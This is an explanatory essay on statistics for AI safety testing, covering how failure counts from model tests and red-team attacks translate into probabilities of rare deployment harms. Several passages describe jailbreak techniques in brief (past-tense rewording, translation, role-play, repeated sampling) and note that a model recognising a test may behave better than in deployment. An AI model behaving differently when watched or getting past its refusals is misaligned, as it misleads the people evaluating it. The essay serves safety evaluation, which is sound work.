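# Converting observed model failure rates into probabilities of rare deployment harms

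## What is measured in testing, and what needs to be known about deployment?

Before a company releases an AI language model, its staff run the model on a set of trial inputs and count how often it does something it should not. After release, the public sends the model far more inputs than the testers tried. Someone has to judge, usually before release, how likely the model is to contribute to a rare and serious harm, such as a poisoning or a large fraud. Statistical methods can convert the test count into a probability of such harm, but each method relies on assumptions that the count alone cannot confirm.

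A *query* is one input to the model, including any earlier conversation, so each new message in a chat makes a new query. A *rollout* is one complete response, or one complete run of actions, that the model produces for a query. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce both harmless and bad rollouts.

### Failures and harms

A *failure* is an output or action that meets a fixed definition of undesired behaviour. A *harm* is damage in the world. Testers count failures, using a *judge* (a person or, more often, another program) to decide which outputs and actions qualify.

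Definitions of failure can be crude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to give useful instructions for making dangerous substances. For chlorine gas, one of its measures checks whether the word "bleach" appears anywhere in the output, so a warning never to mix bleach with vinegar would count too. The paper openly presents the keyword as a proxy, chosen because a program can check it with little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained judge to score each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and calls an output harmful at 0.75 or above. One of its queries asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. A high-scoring answer to that query is a failure but not yet a harm, because nobody has received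 the email.

A failure leads to harm only if someone wants to act on the output, can't get the same help as easily elsewhere, and succeeds. Outputs that no judge flags can also lead to harm. For example, if the test's definition of failure covers only weapons, a judge won't flag a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose.

### Rates over many queries and the risk of one

A *failure rate* is the share of outputs that are failures, and it is meaningful only for a specified source of inputs. The *elicitation probability* of a query, a term from Jones and colleagues, is the probability that a response sampled from the model for that query is a failure. If testers draw queries at random from a source and sample one response to each, the share of failures they observe estimates the average elicitation probability over that source.

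Models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one query in a thousand always makes model A fail and the rest never do, while every query makes model B fail one time in a thousand. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%. Someone who keeps repeating one of the queries that never make model A fail won't see a failure, but someone who keeps repeating any query to model B will probably see one within a thousand or so tries.

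Angell and colleagues show how many failures a test can miss when it uses only one output per query. They took 313 requests for help with wrongdoing from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, without any *jailbreak* (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave one "greedy" output per query, always choosing the most likely next word, it failed on five queries (1.6%). With 10,000 sampled outputs per query, it failed at least once on 74.0% of the queries. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

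The 74% is the share of queries that failed at least once in 10,000 attempts, not a failure rate, and most of those attempts may have been refusals. Judge errors could also inflate it. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one safe output in 10,000 would by itself mark well over half of the queries as failing. Olmo's result eases that worry somewhat, because the same judge scored as many of Olmo's outputs and flagged at least one on fewer than a fifth of the queries.

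### Where the test queries come from

Testers can draw queries at random from a fixed source, or they can use *red-team testing*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail. After a near miss, a searcher will reword the query and try again. If forty of a thousand such attempts produce failures, testers learn that the model can fail and roughly how much effort that takes. They can't assume a 4% failure rate for anyone else, because the proportion depends on how skilled the searcher was and when the search stopped.

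The two approaches can be combined. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful to write 100,000 queries intended to extract dangerous instructions, each drawn independently from the same fixed prompt. The queries are hostile, but because they are sampled at random, they have a well-defined failure rate, which applies to that generator. An attacker who learns from each refusal is a different source of queries, and Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt.

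The *deployment distribution*, the mix of queries that a model receives in real use, differs from the prompts in benchmarks and red-team tests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. A failure rate measured on 313 requests for help with wrongdoing cannot substitute for a failure rate on that traffic, and the test's designers did not intend it to.

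### From a count to a degree of belief

Estimating the probability of harm from test results requires establishing six quantities, each of which depends on the one before it.

1. The number of failures in the test. The judge may mislabel outputs, in either direction.
2. The failure rate on the test's source of inputs. In a small sample, luck alone can push the count well away from its long-run average.
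3. The failure rate on the deployment distribution. Users may send queries unlike the testers', and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does afterwards.
4. The number of failures over the *exposure*, which is the number of uses that the final statement covers, such as a day's or a year's. The forecast of usage may be wrong, or failures may come in clusters, as when a working jailbreak spreads online.
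5. The probability of harm. Often nobody knows what share of failures leads to damage, or how severe the damage would be.
6. A *credence*, meaning a person's degree of belief expressed as a probability. The person may repeat the figure from the previous step as though every assumption behind it were certain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers count 2 failures in 10,000 hostile queries, a rate of one in 5,000. They estimate that one deployment query in 10,000 is hostile in this way and that the others never cause the failure, so the rate in deployment is one in 50 million. A billion uses would then produce 20 failures on average. If one failure in a thousand leads to harm, the expected number of harms is 0.02 and the probability of at least one is about 2%. If hostile queries were ten times as common, that probability would be about 18%. An analyst who thinks the two cases equally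 likely should average them, giving a credence of about 10%. The 2% and the 18% each describe chance in the process itself (aleatory uncertainty), while the averaging reflects the analyst's ignorance of which figure applies (epistemic uncertainty).

### The probability of at least one failure

For the worst outcomes, the expected number of failures matters less than whether there will be any. Let *p* be the probability that one use produces a failure, and let *n* be the number of uses. One use passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another, the probabilities multiply, and all n uses pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is whatever remains:

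P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A simpler form serves when p is small. The quantity (1 − p)^n equals exp(n × ln(1 − p)), and ln(1 − p) is −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on. For small p everything after the first term is negligible, which leaves

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

For rare failures, the answer depends on p and n only through their product, np, which is the expected number of failures.

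If p is one in a million and n is one million, the expected number of failures is 1, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%. The average is 1 despite a 37% probability of no failures because some runs have more than one: the probability is 37% for exactly one failure, 18% for two and 8% for three or more.

| Uses, at one failure per million | Expected failures | Probability of at least one |
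|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95.0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In the upper rows, the expected number and the probability are nearly equal, so it is easy to treat them as the same. Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote on this case, where they set 1 − (1 − p)^n approximately equal to np, and so to 1. They correctly conclude that such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but their formula gives the probability of at least one harmful output in a day, which is 63%.

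The same formula applies to repeated sampling of one query, with p as its elicitation probability. A query that fails on average once in 100,000 rollouts has a 9.5% probability of failing at least once in 10,000 rollouts, and one that fails on average once in 10,000 has a 63% probability. So if 74% of queries produce a failure within 10,000 rollouts, and the judge identifies failures correctly, many of the queries must have elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000 or more.

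Real queries do not all carry the same risk. For a known list of queries, Jones and colleagues replace (1 − p)^n with a product in which each query has its own elicitation probability:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For a given average risk per query, uneven risks can only raise the probability of at least one failure. If a list of a million queries includes one that always fails and the rest never do, the average is still one in a million, but a failure is certain. If users instead draw a million queries at random from a source where one query in a million always fails, they may not draw a failing query, and the probability of at least one failure is 63%, the same as when every query has a one-in-a-million risk.

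The assumption that failures are independent is less likely to hold. When people copy a successful jailbreak from each other, failures cluster. For the same expected number of failures, clustering raises the probability of a period with no failures and of a period with very many.

### The difference in scale

Jones and colleagues report that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. In deployment, by comparison, users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, according to Chatterji and colleagues. By August 2025 the daily total had passed 3 billion, according to company figures in Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

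Usage has grown since. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that the company's method can count one person twice. At the August 2025 ratio of messages to users, 1.2 billion weekly users would send roughly 5 billion messages a day. Each user may now send more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

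Even the older exact count comes to about 30,000 messages a second. A test of 1,000 queries is equivalent to a thirtieth of a second of that traffic. Angell and colleagues sampled 3.13 million rollouts from each model, an unusually large number, but this is equivalent to less than two minutes of traffic.

If one message in a million led to a failure, a test of 1,000 queries drawn from the same traffic would have a 0.1% probability of showing any failures. A service receiving about 2.6 billion messages a day would produce about 2,600 failures daily. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives a similar example of a jailbreak that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in testing but works after about a million in deployment.

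The full daily total is the right exposure only for a failure rate measured over all messages. For a rate measured over requests about chemical weapons, the exposure is the number of those requests. If one message in 100,000 were such a request (another invented figure), the 2025 traffic would contain about 26,000 a day, and a failure rate of one in a thousand would give 26 failures a day.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a test with no failures can precede failures in deployment, because deployment involves far more queries. Jones and colleagues assume matching distributions in their forecasts to isolate this effect of scale. A 1,000-query test has an even chance of showing at least one failure when the failure rate is about one in 1,400. For the 2025 traffic to produce fewer than one expected failure a day, the rate would have to be below one in 2.6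 billion, nearly two million times lower. The method Jones and colleagues use extrapolates from the riskiest test queries and covers up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

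## Which part of the uncertainty is chance, and which is ignorance?

A model that passed its test can still fail in deployment for two reasons. Either the failure rate is as low as the testers believe and a failure occurs by chance over billions of uses, or the rate is higher than they believe. Further testing can reveal a higher rate, but it does nothing to prevent the chance failures.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between chance and ignorance with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 50% on the coin landing heads and 50% on "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail". A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but no reference work will settle the toss. Uncertainty about the toss is called aleatory, from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and uncertainty about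 the word is called epistemic, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

Most forecasts involve both chance and ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two weather forecasters. One is certain that the chance of rain is 50%, while the other's best estimate is 20% but rests on very little data. Like the second forecaster, a developer who has run only a short test has little data behind their estimate of the failure rate.

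### Sources of uncertainty in a model test

| Source | Kind | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Which response the model samples | Aleatory | Nothing, as long as the model samples |
| Which queries users happen to send | Aleatory, for a given deployment distribution | Nothing |
| The failure rate on the test's source of queries | Epistemic | More queries from that source |
| The deployment distribution | Epistemic | Data on real use |
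| The judge's errors | Both | Careful human labels for a sample of outputs |
| The choice of statistical model | Epistemic | No routine method |

A random number generator picks each word of a model's response according to probabilities that the model assigns. Even someone who knew a query's elicitation probability exactly couldn't predict whether the next rollout would fail. Similarly, someone who knew that one message in 100,000 concerns a certain poison couldn't predict what the next message would be.

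A developer can remove the first source of chance by making the model choose its most likely next word at every step, as Angell and colleagues did in their "greedy" runs. Each query then has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, and repeating it gives the same result. The failure rate becomes the share of arriving queries that always produce a failure, so the only remaining chance is in which queries arrive. If the list of queries is fixed too, no chance remains. The developer may still not know whether the model fails on an untried query, but could find out by running the query. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly argue that when each input in a learning problem has exactly one possible output, all the uncertainty is epistemic.

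Ignorance of the failure rate and ignorance of the deployment distribution need different remedies. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as the part that more data would remove, though textbooks often define it that way. In the paper's simplest example, a single hidden coin toss fixes every label in region B, while each label in region A comes from its own independent toss. An observer who samples only from region A never learns anything about the hidden toss, however large the sample, but a single observation from region B reveals it. Whether data can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on where the data come from.

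Suppose a test contains only single questions, while many users hold conversations of fifty turns. A million more single questions would leave the failure rate in long conversations as uncertain as before, unless it is related to the rate on single questions. Testing a few hundred long conversations would reduce that uncertainty considerably. Young also finds that when only a small share of the sample comes from the informative region, the sample size needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one test query in 10,000 came from a long conversation, a test of 1,000 queries would be almost worthless for estimating the failure rate in long conversations.

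An unreliable judge adds both chance and ignorance. A judge that is itself a language model may score the same output differently each time, which is chance. Its long-run rates of false alarms and misses are fixed but unknown, which is ignorance, and they affect every output it scores. Scoring more outputs averages out the chance variation but does not reduce the bias from these error rates.

The statistical model may also be wrong. An analyst might treat all uses as independent draws at one constant rate, even though the developer updates the AI model every month. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare this to estimating a coin's bias when somebody may have swapped the coin partway through. The usual margin of error assumes a single coin, so it doesn't widen to allow for a swap. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts such doubts in a separate category, "ontological" uncertainty,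 meaning doubt about whether the analyst's variables and categories are adequate.

### The probability of a frequency

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981) offer a practical way to separate chance from ignorance. Some people take probability to be a property of repeated experiments, while others take it to be a state of belief. Kaplan and Garrick hold that both groups are right but are using the same word for different ideas. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including imaginary ones, and "probability" for the degree of belief. Their frequency corresponds to a failure rate and their probability to a credence.

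A basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000 can give degrees of belief a scale. A belief of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The person can have the same confidence in a one-off event, such as a particular horse winning a race tomorrow.

They then put two questions about a coin. What is the probability of heads on the next toss? One number answers that. What share of 10,000 tosses will be heads? Here the honest answer is a curve that spreads the observer's credence over the possible shares, and they call this format "probability of frequency". The curve also answers the question about the next toss, because the probability of heads is the curve's average:

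P(next toss is heads) = sum of (credence in each frequency × that frequency)

You can't recover the curve from its average, because many different curves have the same average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. For either coin, the probability of heads on a single toss is one half. In two tosses, the probability of at least one head is 3/4 for the fair coin but 2/3 for the unknown coin.

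Engineers still work this way. Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, recommends replacing every uncertain number in a calculation with a distribution and carrying the distributions through to the end. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe a two-layer version whose inner layer represents chance and whose outer layer represents the engineer's credence. In their example, a structure has an average strength of 50 and bears an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those four figures are exact, the structure's probability of failure is 0.27%. An engineer who is unsure of them has a range of failure probabilities instead and must assign credence to each part of it.

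### Two possible failure rates

Replacing a probability distribution over failure rates with a single average rate can change a deployment forecast by a factor of thirty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 99% credence that a model's failure rate is 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) and 1% credence that it is 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). How likely is at least one failure in a million uses?

One method averages the rates first, which gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. Over a million uses, that is 1.01 expected failures, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−1.01), or about 64%.

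The other method applies the formula to each rate and then averages the results. At the low rate, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.01), about 1%. At the high rate, it is 1 − exp(−100), practically 100%. The average is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, about 2%.

The correct answer is 2%, because the model has the same failure rate, whichever it is, for all million uses. The answer would be 64% if every use ran on a different model, each with an independent 1% probability of being bad. The expected number of failures is about 1.01 in both calculations. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case that the model is bad, which would produce about a hundred failures.

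| Uses | Expected failures | At least one, from the average rate | At least one, averaged over the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 1.01 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 million | 101 | 100% | 64% |

Putting the average rate into the formula can overstate the probability of at least one failure but can never understate it. By Jensen's inequality, if a curve is concave (bends downwards), the average of its heights at several points is never greater than its height at the average point. The probability of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is concave when plotted against p. It rises steeply at first and then flattens out near 1, and its second derivative, −n(n − 1)(1 − p)^(n−2), is never positive.

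The error is small when np is well below 1 at every plausible rate, because the curve is almost straight there. This is why the two methods agree for 100 uses.

The shared rate also makes failures cluster. Given the rate, the uses are independent, but the developer doesn't know the rate, so each result is evidence about all the others. If the first use failed, the developer's credence in the high rate should jump from 1% to 99%, and the probability that the next use fails should rise about a hundredfold. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn structural engineers that ignorance can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who treats ignorance as chance may overlook the dependence. The failures here cluster because they share a rate, whereas when a jailbreak spreads online, one success causes the next. There will be many failures if the rate is high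 and probably none if it is low.

Uneven risks across a known list of queries instead raise the probability of at least one failure. In that case all the queries, risky and safe, occur in deployment, whereas here only one of the two possible rates is the true one.

### When to use the expected number

If every failure does about the same damage and the damage adds up, the expected number of failures is the right summary. A company that refunds customers for wrong answers will pay a hundred times as much for a hundred errors as for one, so it should budget for the expected 1.01 refunds. It doesn't need to separate chance from ignorance, because the expected total doesn't depend on how the failures cluster.

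When the first failure causes most of the damage, the probability of at least one failure matters more than the expected number of failures. Examples are the release of a dangerous method that others can copy, or an error that forces the developer to shut the service down. The figure to use is then 2%, and the expected number would overstate the danger by a factor of fifty. Many harms fall between these cases, which is one reason to keep the whole distribution. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance.

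The summary also depends on whether the developer would respond to a failure. If the developer would notice the first failure and withdraw the model at once, there could be at most one failure, and the expected number would fall from 1.01 to 0.02. If the failure rate were known to be one in a million, the same policy would reduce the expected number only from 1 to 0.63. Withdrawal prevents more failures on average in the two-rate case because nearly all the expected failures come from the high rate, at which stopping after the first would prevent about 99 more.

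In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel on earthquake hazard reached the related conclusion that a decision should rest on the average hazard alone if nobody expects to learn much during a project's lifetime. If the estimate may change, the decision should allow for that, because strengthening a finished building costs a lot if the estimate rises, while little is saved if it falls. An AI developer faces a similar asymmetry if withdrawing a model that people rely on costs more than delaying its release.

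Further testing could also remove part of the 2%. If the developer ran another 100,000 queries drawn from the deployment distribution, the high rate would produce ten failures on average, and the probability of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. Seeing no failures would nearly rule out the high rate and reduce the probability of a failure in deployment to 1%. The remaining 1% is chance at the low rate, which no test can remove.

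### Is the distinction real?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. On their account, the label depends on the modeller's choice of model, so it can change when the model does. For example, someone who had the AI model and knew the starting value of its random number generator could in principle work out a response in advance, even though the sampling looks like pure chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that noise in one model can become structure in a richer model that tracks more variables.

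How a model divides uncertainty between chance and ignorance affects the confidence bounds that analysts report. The National Academies panel compares two models of earthquakes at a site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events at a steady rate, and the other assumes an uncertain number of faults in uncertain positions. Both give about the same average hazard, but the second counts far more of the uncertainty as epistemic. A statement such as "we are 90% confident that the yearly risk is below this level" would therefore change with the choice of model, even with no new knowledge about earthquakes. The same would be true of a 90% bound on an AI model's failure rate.

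The 2% does not depend on labels in this way. To calculate it correctly, the analyst has to know which unknowns the million uses share. Each use draws its own random numbers, so luck in sampling tends to even out, but all the uses share one model and therefore one failure rate. An analyst who classifies uncertainty about that rate as chance and another who classifies it as ignorance will both get 2%, provided neither lets the rate vary from one use to the next. A report by PNNL, a US national laboratory, proposes a general way to check doubtful labels, which is to switch them and see whether the lessons for decision-makers change.

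The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected objective chance. According to *It's all in your head* (2026), he held that a probability always expresses somebody's rational degree of belief, even when it is about a coin or a die. The National Academies panel gives an example that supports his view. A rational person should accept the same bet on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty seems to be chance, and after it, when the coin has landed but is still covered and only ignorance is left.

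Forecasting failures depends much less than one might expect on whether the model has an objective chance of failing. De Finetti proved that if a person thinks the order of the results carries no information, their beliefs have the same mathematical form as credences spread over an unknown rate. Someone who denies that objective chance exists can therefore do the two-rate calculation unchanged. Kaplan and Garrick don't need objective chance either, since they define frequency as the result that a very long run of trials would give.

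In machine learning, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticise the distinction on other grounds in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric", for instance, can refer to the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and these can all differ. They instead define uncertainty as the loss a person expects even after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data would lower that loss. This suits a release decision well, because the developer can compare the expected reduction in loss from another week of testing with the cost of that week.

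In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty. They also cite experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds, computed for the same neural networks, had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice they measured nearly the same thing. They argue that the distinction is even less clear for chatbots, because asking the user a question can make a seemingly irreducible ambiguity reducible.

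Much of this criticism concerns a model's uncertainty about its own answers. A tester who wants to know how often the model fails has an easier task, because they can send one query 10,000 times to measure the chance in sampling directly and draw fresh queries to learn about the average rate. Kirchhof and colleagues think the terms are worth keeping if authors define them and say what they are for. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep them, since the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. An agent facing an ambiguous request should ask for clarification, and one that lacks a fact should look it up or defer. Li and colleagues take a firmer position for engineering and warn that blending the two can seriously bias an analysis.

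One of the conflicts Kirchhof and colleagues describe does apply to testing. They imagine a learner who has narrowed an unknown probability to two candidates, 0 and 1. The learner has almost no epistemic uncertainty if it is defined by how many candidates remain, but the maximum amount if it is defined by how far the candidates disagree. The developer with two possible failure rates is in a similar position, and the amount of disagreement depends on the number of uses. In a single use, a failure is very unlikely under either rate, but over a million uses, the probability of a failure is 1% under one rate and practically 100% under the other.

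## When does an observed frequency justify a degree of belief?

The two-rate calculation assumed a developer with 99% credence in a low failure rate and 1% in a high one, but did not explain how anyone could arrive at such credences. A tester who sees 3 successes in 200 attacks and concludes that the next attack has a 1.5% probability of success has made two inferences. The first is from the observed frequency to a chance, meaning the underlying failure rate. The second, from that chance to a credence about a particular use, is much easier to defend.

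### From a chance to a credence

The philosopher David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, named the rule for this step the Principal Principle. Let A be an outcome, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any other evidence that is *admissible* at that time. A reasonable person's initial credences then satisfy

credence in A, given X and E = x

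Lewis imagines a coin that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Someone who stubbornly remains sure that the chance of heads is 50% should have 50% credence in heads on the next toss. The earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance, and this person is already sure of it.

Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in the outcome only by affecting credence in the chance. Earlier tosses and the physical details of the coin are admissible, but a witness's report that the coin has just landed heads is not, and anyone who trusts the witness should be nearly certain of heads. For an AI model, earlier test results are admissible evidence about the next rollout, but a transcript of that rollout is not. Schwarz explains in *Can evidence be inadmissible?* that the rule would contradict probability theory without this restriction, because someone who knew that A had not happened would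 have to give A a credence of both x and zero. According to *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Lewis later replaced the principle with a variant, though the two hardly differ for cases like coin tosses.

People seldom know the chance. If they divide their credence among several possible chances, the principle implies that their credence in the outcome should be the average of those chances, weighted by their credence in each, as in the two-rate calculation.

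Chances also change over time. In another of Lewis's examples, a walker who picks turns at random has a 42% chance of reaching the centre of a labyrinth by noon. Half an hour of bad turns cuts this to 26%, and a lucky stretch then raises it to 78%. Similarly, the chance that a long conversation ends in a failure may be tiny at the first message and large after thirty refused requests.

### From a frequency to a chance

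Lewis insists that chance and frequency are different. The same chance can produce quite different frequencies. If each of 200 independent attacks has a 1% chance of success, the probability of exactly three successes is 18%, and the probability of none is 13%.

Philosophers use the term *direct inference* for taking the frequency in a class as the probability for one of its members. In Thorn's example from *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, 5% of dogs have fleas, so the probability that a neighbour's dog has fleas is 5%. Insurers and doctors routinely reason this way. Direct inference requires the frequency in the whole class, so a tester who has only a sample must first allow for sampling error.

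Flint is also a dachshund, and dachshunds may have a different rate. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, so a reliable figure for dachshunds should override the figure for dogs. Thorn finds the main elements of this approach in John Venn's work of 1866. In *Evidential Probability*, Kyburg (1991) also treats finding the correct class as the central problem and offers rules for doing so.

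Kyburg states frequencies as intervals, and on his account the frequency in a narrower class overrides the frequency in a broader one only if their intervals conflict. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a degree, and the share among southern Californians is somewhere between 10% and 40%. That range includes 25%, so on Kyburg's account the probability that a southern Californian has a degree is also 25%.

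Thorn argues that Kyburg's rule allows some inferences that it should block. Suppose a model fails in one chat per million overall, and the few tests in Welsh show only that its failure rate there is below one in a thousand. Kyburg's rule would let the developer apply the one-in-a-million figure to a Welsh chat, because that figure lies within the interval for Welsh. Classes with less testing have wider intervals, so the rule is more likely to let a developer apply a reassuring general figure to them.

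De Finetti's proof that people can reason about an unknown rate without believing in objective chance depends on a condition called exchangeability. A person's credences about a series of results are *exchangeable* if they depend only on the number of failures and not on their order. If there is one failure in three uses, for instance, it must be equally likely to come first, second or third. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, summarises de Finetti's representation theorem: exchangeable beliefs about an infinite series of yes-or-no results are mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. For a particular series of n uses with k failures, this means

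P(series) = weighted average, over all rates p, of p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The weights are fixed by the person's credences about the series, and they behave exactly like credences about an unknown rate.

As in the two-rate case, each failure shifts weight towards the higher rates. After a long series, most of the weight is on the rates closest to the observed frequency. This is how someone who judges the results exchangeable learns from that frequency.

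The theorem doesn't supply the starting weights or show that anyone ought to judge a series exchangeable. In a blog post on the theorem, Schwarz doubts that rational credences should be symmetrical in this way. For a deployment forecast, the exchangeable series also has to include the later uses, not just the test results. If a tester's expectations about a result depend on whether it came from the test or from a real user, the theorem gives no common rate for the two.

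### One conversation, several failure rates

A user might ask a chatbot about dangerous doses of insulin, get a refusal, and reword the question a dozen times. That conversation belongs to several classes, each with its own failure rate (the figures are invented).

| Class | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All chats | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Medical chats | 1 in 50,000 |
| Chats by a persistent attacker | 1 in 200 |
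| Medical chats by a persistent attacker | Unknown |

When a persistent attacker asks a model for medical advice, the conversation belongs to several classes, each with its own failure rate. Philosophers call the problem of deciding which rate gives the probability of failure in this conversation the *reference class problem*. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. By that rule, medical chats and chats by persistent attackers are both better classes than all chats, but the rule doesn't settle which of the two to use, because neither contains the other. Medical chats by persistent attackers would be a better class than either, but nobody has data on it. Reichenbach advised making no judgement in such a case.

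Thorn thinks a partial answer is sometimes reasonable. If 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and a dachshund is both, one can put its probability of living to twelve between 40% and 60%. Applying the same reasoning to the insulin conversation gives a probability between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200, a 250-fold range.

Even that range may be too narrow, because the rates in two classes don't determine the rate in their overlap. If persistent attackers accounted for one in every thousand medical chats and for all the medical failures, the rate in the overlap would be 1 in 50, four times the top of the range.

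Narrowing the class further soon stops helping. A class that contains only this conversation has a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which. Contrived classes are worse. For example, a class made up of this conversation and every past chat that failed has a failure rate close to 100%. Theories of direct inference are meant to exclude such classes, but Thorn finds that most of these theories rely on an unexplained notion of which classes are suitable.

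Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem affect other interpretations of probability besides frequency, including those that treat it as degree of belief. In his view, the interpretations that escape the problem do so by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, so that one figure applies given that the chat is medical and another given that the user is a persistent attacker. These figures don't contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that people must still work out which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling the figures credences does not solve the problem until someone settles which objective facts should constrain them.

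The problem is less serious for totals than for individuals. A developer can forecast the total number of failures from the rate for all chats, as long as the mix of chats stays the same. If persistent attackers became twice as common, the overall rate would rise even if the rates among attackers and among everyone else didn't change. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A moderator deciding whether to cut off the insulin user faces a single case.

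### What 3 successes in 200 attacks establish

Suppose a red team gets dangerous dosing advice from a model in 3 of 200 attacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, estimating the contents of an urn from a sample of marbles assumes that the draws are independent and that each has the same probabilities. Red-team attacks usually meet neither condition.

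Attackers choose prompts they expect to work and may count only their best attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate is a definite estimate only when success, the distribution of attack goals and the conditions on the attacker are specified. They examine a study that credited one jailbreaking method with 89% success and a rival with 31%. For the 89% figure, a goal counted as achieved if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the rival method had one response per goal. Repeated sampling alone can raise the count greatly, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 plain harmful prompts, at a setting that makes its output very random, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

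Attackers also learn as they go. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. If the 200 attacks came from four such campaigns, the sample size is four. The order of the results also matters. Three successes in the last ten attacks suggest that the attacker has found a method and that attack 201 has a much higher than 1.5% chance of working. Three in the first ten, followed by 190 refusals, suggest an early weakness that can no longer be exploited. A tester who draws different conclusions from these two orders does not regard the attacks as exchangeable.

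Developers then patch the weaknesses, so the count comes from a model that nobody will deploy. Rerunning the three successful prompts shows only whether the patch stops those prompts. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from reliably avoiding the harm, and cites published attacks that get past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it or framing it as role-play. The failure rate after the patch may be far lower or almost unchanged.

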